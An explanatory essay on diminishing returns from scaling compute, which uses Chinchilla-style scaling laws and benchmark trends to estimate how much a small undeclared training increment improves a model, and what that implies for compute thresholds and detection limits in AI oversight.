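# Diminishing returns from scaling, and how small a training increment oversight needs to detect

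## Why does it matter how much a little extra training buys?

An AI model such as GPT-4 is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs a program that shows the model data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the model's outputs fit the data better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Models generally perform better when developers use more compute to train them, but each additional unit of compute improves performance by less than the one before. This pattern is called diminishing returns.

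People who oversee AI developers test models or check what a company's chips have been doing, and neither kind of check finds everything. They can perhaps tolerate missing a little extra training if it only ever improves performance a little, but not if it sometimes improves performance a lot.

### How much compute goes into a model

FLOP measures the total number of operations, not how many happen per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, took just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. GPT-4 probably took more. The largest training run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok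 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One A100 would need about 50,000 years to do that much computation. Developers finish in months because they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

Many of these figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a database, but the estimates rely on an assumed link between compute and performance, so using them as evidence for that link would be circular.

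The totals have also grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (90% confidence interval four to six). A training increment is training added to a run or to a finished model, and it is best measured as a share of the compute already spent. But a small share of a very large run can be as much compute as a large run used a few years earlier. For example, 1% of the Grok 4 run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what Heim and Koessler treated in mid-2024 as the lower edge of the frontier.

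Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, code and other data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model". Post-training then shapes what the model does. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Post-training used to take far less compute than pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements now come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, though more pretraining compute still helps.

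### Loss, and two ways to draw the same curve

Researchers track pretraining by measuring loss. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured on data the developer held out of training. A lower loss means the model predicts that data better.

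OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses under the equivalent name of log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithm is the natural one, GPT-4 gave the right token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric mean) and the recent model about 47%. The loss alone doesn't show whether a gain of seven percentage points is small. No model can predict text and code perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, whose value is unknown. The reducible loss is the part above this floor, which more parameters or data could still remove.

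Diminishing returns look different depending on how one draws them. Take an invented curve on which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.10, and start from a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding another 10²⁵ lowers the loss by 0.030. Adding 10²⁵ again lowers it by 0.018, and by the ninth addition the gain is down to 0.005. On an ordinary linear axis the curve flattens out and further spending looks futile. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten, the very same points form a straight line, and a developer who can multiply compute every year keeps improving at a steady rate. (Real curves bend even on a logarithmic axis as the loss nears its floor.)

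On the invented curve, 1% more compute lowers the loss by 0.0004, about a seventieth of the reduction from doubling compute. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so it increases by 1% in a little over two days and by 10% in about three weeks.

The argument depends on two properties of the curve, and a curve can have one without the other. It is shallow, so large gains in performance require many times more compute. It is also smooth, so performance doesn't jump suddenly within any small stretch. A measure of performance could rise slowly on average over four orders of magnitude of compute and still make most of its progress in one narrow band. A developer just below that band would gain a great deal from a small increment of training.

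### Why regulators count compute at all

By 2024, both the European Union and the United States had written compute thresholds into their rules. A developer that uses more training compute than the threshold takes on extra duties. Regulators wanted an early, rough sign of which models might be dangerous, and Heim and Koessler argue that compute was the best one available.

Part of their case is practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design and the quantity of training data, or from records of hardware use, whereas data quality has many dimensions and benchmarks go out of date. Companies plan large runs carefully because the runs are expensive, so they can estimate the total compute before training starts, and a regulator can ask for precautions, such as better protection against theft of the model, while the run is still under way. The company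 that rents out the chips can confirm how much they were used without seeing the model's design or its data. Training cost also rises with compute. At an optimistic 2024 rental price, Heim and Koessler put the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and for 10²⁶ at about $70 million, so most start-ups and university groups fall well below the threshold.

The rest of the case depends on the scaling curve. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss tends to go with more capability, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for worse things and rely on them more. For the same reason, compute is hard to game. A developer can lower a benchmark score without weakening the model, but cutting compute makes the model less capable for a given design and training method.

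This last point is sound for large cuts but weak for small ones. On the invented curve above, a developer who trims a run by 1% to stay under a threshold raises the model's loss by only 0.0004. This matters less if the threshold only decides which models get examined, since a model just under it is about as dangerous as one just over it. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds this way, as an initial filter, and then testing the model itself to decide which precautions are ultimately necessary. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute, loss, capability and risk are only imperfectly correlated.

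That case also doesn't directly support claims about small increments, because the correlations come from comparing models whose training compute differs by large factors. They can hold well across that range and still be of little use for predicting how 1% more training compute will affect a particular model.

### The argument for letting small increments pass

The same curve invites a lenient view of enforcement. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

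1. Performance rises slowly, and without jumps, as training compute grows.
2. A developer who adds a small amount of training that nobody has declared or examined therefore gains little.
3. Oversight can therefore work with a detection limit above zero, the detection limit being the smallest violation or improvement that a method finds with a stated probability.

A version of the opening claim appears in Appendix C.4 of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They explain in the appendix that they leave "thousands" vague because a precise figure would suggest that some particular quantity is special. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same job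 in slightly more time, they write, and a developer who puts slightly more compute into training or inference (running a finished model) can, "all else equal", usually expect a model that performs only slightly better. In support, they cite a study of how predictable benchmark scores are, the GPT-4 technical report and OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, all from 2024 or earlier.

This modest claim serves only to justify a loose definition. Baker and colleagues do not argue that small violations are harmless, and some of what they write suggests otherwise. They exclude small-scale computing largely for practical reasons. Checking it would mean intruding on consumer hardware, and methods that rely on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They add that a frontier model might not have to be deployed at scale to be dangerous.

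They also note that small violations can add up to a large one, and suggest lowering the limit for each check to allow for this. Ten hidden increments of 1%, compounded, increase training by about 10%, and seventy double it. So an overseer has to set its tolerance for the total over some period, not for each increment on its own.

### What "all else equal" leaves out

The claim depends heavily on the condition "all else equal", which means that the model's design, the training method, the data, the split between pretraining and post-training, and the amount of computing the model does when it answers all stay the same. Under that condition, an increment is just more of the same training. But a developer with a hidden 1% of extra computing has no particular reason to use it that way.

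Figures from Heim and Koessler make this worrying, although they use them for another purpose. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, yet post-training enhancements could improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Some of those enhancements involve little or no training, and all of them need a base model that already took a lot of compute to train, so the two figures don't show how much improvement a given amount of fine-tuning produces. Still, they rule out any general rule that a small amount of extra compute brings only a small gain. Heim and Koessler propose counting only pretraining compute towards thresholds, partly because fine-tuning would barely change the total. They are right about the total, but that is also why it can fail to reflect a large improvement in the model.

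OpenAI's recent figures offer similar evidence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that the company's graph shows little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is shaky because the way the models split text into tokens may have changed, but OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The graph doesn't show whether the extra training was small, and OpenAI may have used a great deal of compute for it.

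A defender of the argument could reasonably narrow it, so that an overseer tolerates a little more pretraining on the same sort of data but is strict about everything else. That version is much easier to believe, but it requires the overseer to know what kind of training took place as well as how much.

### Detecting the training, or detecting the improvement

"Detection" can mean finding out that training took place. The evidence for this is physical or documentary, such as which chips ran and for how long, how much power they drew, log entries and staff accounts. The amount of training is naturally measured in FLOP or as a share of a cluster's work. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within such methods' margin of error. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, for example, 1% is 1,000 chips.

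Detecting extra training can also mean finding out that the model has become better at something. The evidence then comes from tests, and the change is naturally measured as a difference in scores. A tester does not need to know anything about chips, but does need access to the new version of the model and a test of the ability that changed.

Heavy use of compute and a detectable change in the model can each occur without the other. A company can use a large amount of compute on a failed run that leaves nothing for a test to find, and a short bout of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while using little power. Diminishing returns make it matter less if someone counting chip-hours misses a training run, because the run improved the model little, but they also cause tests to miss training, because a small improvement is hard to tell from chance variation in the scores.

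So a developer who hides 1% of a cluster's work and uses it for ordinary pretraining may well escape both checks, but gains almost nothing. If the developer uses it for post-training instead, the chip records look the same, and detection depends on whether somebody tests the model again afterwards for the right ability.

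## How much does the loss fall when training compute rises slightly?

Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate how much a small addition to pretraining lowers the loss. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to compute, parameters or data. Researchers train many fairly small models and fit the formula's constants to the losses those models reach. The fitted formula then lets them predict the loss of a much larger run.

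### From the first laws to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is compute. Under this power law, a given percentage increase in compute always lowers the loss by the same percentage, and each doubling lowers it by about 3.4%. The formula has no floor, though they note that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and only a little on more data.

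Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how much data to use. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so using the loss at that point to judge shorter runs makes them look worse than they are.

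To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but saw only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla reached a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test text. Their formula, often called the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

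where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms together make up the reducible loss.

The constants originally published for the Chinchilla loss formula were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the program used to find the original constants had stopped too early. Those constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

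| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second, independent recovery of the data from the chart. This recovery confirms that the original confidence interval for how best to divide compute was more than forty times too narrow, and that the central finding of equal growth still holds.

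In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same model designs. Refitting the law with three different sets of counts did not significantly change any of the five constants. They then deliberately added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters from every model's count, when the smallest model had only 42 million. Under these changes, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897.

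### What a small increment buys

A developer has to divide compute between the formula's two inputs, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to run the model on the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, so for a fixed C, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens.

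Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size term by about α% of itself, while the loss of data raises the data term by about β% of itself. At the best division these two effects cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Putting D = C/6N into this condition gives N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the formula simplifies to

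L = E + K · C^(−g), with g = αβ/(α+β)

where K is a constant. Runs that divide compute this way are called compute-optimal. The original constants give g = 0.155 and the refit gives g = 0.178. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent, and raising both by that much changes g by only about 0.01.

Multiplying compute by r removes a share 1 − r^(−g) of the reducible loss:

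| Training compute | Reducible loss removed, original constants | Reducible loss removed, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 10% more | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| One third more | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| 2 times | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| 4 times | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| 10 times | 30.0% | 33.7% |

For small increments, the share removed is g times the increment. That share stays small even if α is badly wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted parameters, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. With the refitted β, 1% more compute would then remove between 0.13% and 0.21%. Another of their distortions stretched or squeezed the differences in size between models. This moved α between about 0.11 and 1.1, so the share removed would be between 0.08% and 0.27%.

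Multiplying these shares by the remaining reducible loss gives the absolute fall in loss. Under the refit, a compute-optimal model at 10²⁵ FLOP has about 310 billion parameters, trains on 5.3 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.91, of which 0.095 is reducible. Using 10% more compute lowers the loss by 0.0016. With the original constants, the reducible loss is 0.145 and 10% more compute lowers the loss by 0.0021. With either set of constants, a 1% increase lowers the loss by about 0.0002 and a tenfold increase lowers it by 0.03 to 0.04. The invented curve in the previous section fell by 0.10 for each tenfold increase, which is steeper than either fit at this scale.

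The gain also depends on which run receives the extra compute. Adding 1% (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) to a run the size of Grok 4's lowers the loss by about 0.0001. Adding the same amount to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would lower its loss by 0.007 to 0.009, 70 to 80 times as much. So if an overseer tolerates 1% of a very large company's training compute because it would barely improve the company's best model, that compute is still enough to improve a smaller model considerably.

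### Extending a run that has already been planned

The table compares compute-optimal runs of different sizes. A developer with a little undeclared compute is more likely to keep the model it has and train it on more tokens, which leaves N unchanged. For small increments, the loss falls by almost the same amount either way.

The two quantities in the balance condition are equal, and λ denotes their common value. The size term is then λ/α and the data term is λ/β, so the reducible loss is λ(1/α + 1/β), which equals λ/g. A new compute-optimal run with 1% more compute lowers the loss by 1% of g times the reducible loss, or 1% of λ. Training the existing model on 1% more tokens lowers the data term by 1% of β · B/D^β, which is also 1% of λ. The two reductions differ only for larger additions. At 10²⁵ FLOP, extending the run by 10% achieves about 99% of the loss reduction that a new optimal run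 would. Doubling its length achieves around 95%, and training for ten times as long achieves 82–87%.

Many models are not compute-optimal, often by design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter are smaller for the same training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The data term in their loss is already low, so more tokens help less. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, extending training lowers the loss only 66–72% as much as it would for the compute-optimal model. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, the figure is 43–52%.

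A model trained on too little data gains more from further training than a compute-optimal model does. If its ratio of tokens to parameters is a tenth of the optimum, it gains 40–50% more. GPT-3 and Gopher, for example, had only one or two tokens per parameter. But Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the largest models in a developer's range are still often close to compute-optimal, so the table is a reasonable guide for the models that matter most to regulators.

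Czech and colleagues also examined a common shortcut for dividing compute between model size and training data, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute. Applied to Meta's published data for Llama 3 and extended to that model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the shortcut recommends about 60% too many tokens. The resulting model is only as good as an optimal one trained with 6.5% less compute. Gopher was much further from optimal. By the refitted formula, an optimal run could have matched it with about half the compute. A developer can therefore gain more from planning its runs better, without extra chips, than from a hidden 1% increase in compute.

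The formula describes finished runs whose learning-rate schedules matched their length. When Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute, it always came from a model in the last 15% of its run. Earlier checkpoints have a higher loss than the formula predicts for the compute used so far, and the loss then catches up with the prediction by the end of the run. Using the table to estimate how much a run will improve after a checkpoint at 85% would therefore probably give too low a figure. A developer who simply resumes a finished run may gain less than the formula predicts, because the learning rate has typically fallen to a tenth of its peak.

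### Does everyone end up with nearly the same model?

If large additions of compute reduce loss so little, the biggest spenders may struggle to stay ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models this by comparing two developers. The "meek" one always spends $1,000 on a training run, which at the start buys 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The paper relates loss to compute with L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7, which is close to the original Chinchilla law for compute-optimal runs.

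With these assumptions, the leader's advantage grows to a loss difference of about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks. After ten years the difference is 0.09, even though the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. After twenty years it is about 0.01, although by then a single run would cost the leader over $100 trillion. Gundlach and colleagues say that stopping the growth in spending after five years barely changes the result. The exponent has a larger effect, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the advantage peaks after about ten years.

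This convergence depends on shared progress as well as diminishing returns. Each year, the meek developer gets about 3.9 times as much effective compute for the same money. Without that progress, its loss would stay where it started, and the gap would grow towards its whole reducible loss of 0.85. So the model supports a claim about what happens over many years when everyone benefits from the same improvements. It doesn't show that a large difference in compute doesn't matter at any given moment.

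The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues find that models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best ones on a benchmark. They have no good data on training budgets, so they use parameter counts as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap looks constant or growing.

They also convert differences in loss into the number of tokens an ideal observer would need to read to decide, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts text better. That number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For a 1% increment at 10²⁵ FLOP, it comes to 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, or a few dozen pages. The true number is probably much higher, because the statistical test behind this estimate is designed for text that came from one of the two models. On ordinary text, the models' scores on individual tokens can differ by much more than 0.0002 in either direction,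 so an observer needs more text to average out the variation.

Gundlach and colleagues limit their argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of data. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to training on data that models generate themselves, where a developer changes what the model is learning. They also accept that a tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens.

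### The scaling paradox

In the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "scaling paradox" for the contrast between these remarkably poor returns and the fast progress in AI, much of which developers credit to scale. The poor returns are hard to see on the usual charts because both axes are logarithmic and a different scale on each makes the line look steep.

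The Chinchilla law has a larger exponent, but that exponent applies only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute with the refitted constants and 88 times with the original ones. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before, so if the law held for them, each had about half the reducible loss of its predecessor.

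Ord's explanation is that early language models cost little compared with what a large company could afford, so developers could multiply their budgets repeatedly, and they expected the results to be worth the money.

For oversight, the exponents support the view that a small increase in compute barely lowers the loss. But developers are willing to pay a lot for small reductions in loss, which suggests that these reductions matter. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $63 million more in chips and, by the fits above, lowers the loss by only 0.03 to 0.04.

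### How far the fits can be trusted

Estimates of the floor E depend heavily on the formula and on how researchers fit it. The two versions of the Chinchilla law give values of E that differ by 0.12, which is more than the reducible loss that the refit leaves at 10²⁵ FLOP. A statement such as "1% more compute removes 0.18% of the reducible loss" is less precise than it sounds, because the size of the reducible loss is poorly known.

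Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, make the problem clearer. They find that extra parameters and extra data help more together than the Chinchilla law allows, and they add one constant, k, to account for this:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 recovers the Chinchilla law. On Videau and colleagues' own set of 134 training runs, the best value of k is 0.31, and the estimated floor, E, drops from 1.75 to 1.14. On the Farseer set of 404 runs, it drops from 0.45 to 0.03. Loss levels aren't comparable between the two sets because the data differ. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor is close to zero. A lower k and a higher E can produce much the same curve over the range they tested, and none of their runs is large enough to distinguish between them.

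Their formula also has a compute-optimal form, with exponent k · αβ/(α+β). For their own runs this exponent is 0.105, against 0.162 when they fit the Chinchilla law to the same data. A 1% increase in compute therefore removes a smaller share of the reducible loss under their formula, but the reducible loss is larger. At 10²⁵ FLOP the absolute gain is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 under the Chinchilla law. On the Farseer data it is 0.0003, compared with 0.00016. Uncertainty about the floor thus changes the estimated gain by roughly a factor of two, but the gain is tiny either way. The law from Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor, gives about 0.0007.

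Limited data, by contrast, reduces the gain from extra compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their data, so nearly every extra token was new to the model. A developer that has run out of good text has to repeat some of it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula for this situation. Under this formula, any finite dataset has its own lowest achievable loss, above E, and past a certain model size the best achievable loss gets worse even with unlimited compute. For such a developer, the table overstates how much another 10% of compute would lower the loss.

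Another weakness is that these formulas were fitted to runs far smaller than the ones regulators care about. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal compute, their largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3,000 times smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer fits extend to somewhat larger runs. Videau and colleagues tested their formula on runs with at most 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens, or under 7 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4 used about 7,000 times as much compute.

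Shorter extrapolations have held up. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a law fitted to runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP correctly predicted the loss of a run eight times larger than any of them. It also finds that a change in model design can alter the exponent itself, so the better design's compute advantage over a standard one grows from 1.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 2.7 times at 10²⁵. This would change a fixed table of increments only slightly, because an advantage growing at that rate requires an exponent only about 5% larger. For example, a 1% increment would remove 0.19% of the reducible loss instead of 0.18%.

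Developers often keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed as they scale up. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that this leaves the scaling law's constants poorly determined when the two exponents are similar, because the size term and the data term then shrink almost in step and the fit can't separate them. Such a fit may predict the next run with the same ratio quite well, but it is much less informative about training an existing model further, which changes the ratio.

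Even a good fit predicts the slope of the loss curve better than its height. When Videau and colleagues tested the Chinchilla law on runs larger than any in the fitted data, its predictions were off by an average of 2.5% on one dataset and 5.2% on the other. At a loss of 1.9, that is an error of 0.05 to 0.10, which is more than the loss falls when compute rises tenfold. Their own formula had an average error of 0.7% in its best case. If that accuracy carried over to 10²⁵ FLOP, the error would be about 0.013, roughly as much as the loss falls when compute doubles. An inspector who compared a model's measured loss with the loss predicted from its declared compute could therefore miss a run that had used twice the declared amount.

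## Does a small fall in loss mean a small gain in capability?

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but an overseer wants to know what the model can do, such as fix bugs or help someone build a weapon. Researchers connect the two by giving many models the same tests and comparing the scores with the models' losses or training compute. The scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so the effect of a small fall in loss depends on where the model already is on the curve.

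### Turning loss into a test score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted scores on multiple-choice tests in two steps. They began with the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law, with its own constants for each test, predicts this from the number of parameters and training tokens. They then converted task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped function, which can be written as

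accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is how far the score can rise above b, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of that rise, and k sets its steepness.

A weak model guesses, so its accuracy stays near the chance level b even while its loss improves. A strong model already answers nearly every question correctly, so its accuracy can't rise much further. Between these extremes, accuracy rises quickly as loss falls. For a model whose accuracy has risen a share s of the way from b to its maximum, the slope of accuracy against loss is proportional in size to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.0475 at 95%. The same small fall in loss therefore adds about five times as much accuracy at the midpoint as at 95%.

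Near the top of a benchmark's score range, a model can improve considerably with hardly any change in its score. The LessWrong forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In the toy model, a score of 50% determines an AI model's position on Epoch AI's general capability scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4.

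To fit their curves, Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of data. Training them took less than 1% of the compute used for the two models whose scores they wanted to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of the eight tests, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was about 4 points. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and amount of data, without using the task loss, the average error was over 30 points.

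An error of 4 points may be acceptable for planning a training run, but it is several times larger than the likely effect of a small increment. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, which covers models up to about early 2025, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rise by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rise by around 17 points, with much more scatter. A 10% increase in compute is about 4% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If the trends hold for such a small increase, it adds about 0.5 points on GPQA Diamond, or one of its 198 questions, and 0.7 points on MATH Level 5.

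### Why an average rises more smoothly than its parts

These trends are averages over many questions, and an average can rise gently while individual abilities rise steeply at different levels of compute. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, a model's success at each one climbs from 10% to 90% while compute roughly triples (half an order of magnitude), and the midpoints of these climbs are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. At any given level of compute, only about ten skills are partway through this climb. Adding 10% more compute then raises the average by 0.8 points, but it raises a skill at its midpoint by 9 points.

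Real scores have a strong common component. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results on standard tests for 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training method. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that explain most of the variation between models. A single combination, close to an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

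Within each family, the general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Ruan and colleagues then used scores on simple tests to predict performance on more complicated ones. They also used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on multi-step agent tasks.

The remaining variation matters if the ability that worries an overseer departs from the average. Held, Hall and colleagues measured such departures directly in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). They trained 255 models on three datasets, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and fitted a power law to the ratio between the errors on two kinds of material. If the ratio of the higher error to the lower falls as compute rises, performance on the weaker material is catching up.

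On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gaps between most subjects narrowed as compute rose. For models trained on one of the datasets, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and technology questions and from 3.16 to an expected 1.61 on the humanities. If each followed a power law over that range, 10% more compute lowered the loss by about 0.9% in science and technology and 1.4% in the humanities. In other areas the gaps grew. The models improved on American, Nigerian and Sri Lankan English, but the latter two fell further behind American English in relative terms. On a set of tests for risky behaviour, risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining but adversarial risks did not.

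Because of these differences, an overseer can't treat the average rate of improvement as an upper limit for every ability. But the differences are moderate and come from small models, and they don't suggest that a 1% increment would transform one subject and leave the rest unchanged.

### How much accuracy a pretraining budget makes attainable

Post-training can change a score without changing the pretraining loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how well the best post-trained models do for a given amount of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with over 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the 98th percentile score at a given pretraining compute, rather than the maximum, to exclude unusually high scores.

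This boundary also follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable accuracy is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 70% on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on MATH Level 5, 54% on MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next. In four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But compute was only moderately informative. The S-curve's error on later models, by a standard measure for this kind of estimate, was about 21% lower than that of a constant that ignored compute.

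For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may come from longer training, because the comparison fixes parameter count but not compute. But Zhang and colleagues also found that base models come close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro and fall well short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. For an overseer, pretraining compute is therefore a better guide to how much a model knows than to how well it reasons, because post-training can add a lot to reasoning scores.

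### The Capabilities Index and a 10% increment

A single test stops being informative once models approach the top of its curve. Epoch AI avoids this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

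score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

They fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit used no information about compute, so they could examine how capability depends on compute without having assumed the relationship.

For this they needed models that differ in compute but share a training method, and they had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. In every family they fitted

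C = k · ln(compute) + constant

and found k to be 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 respectively, with an average of 0.168. They trust the Llama 3.1 value least, because it is unexpectedly low and they could not find out why.

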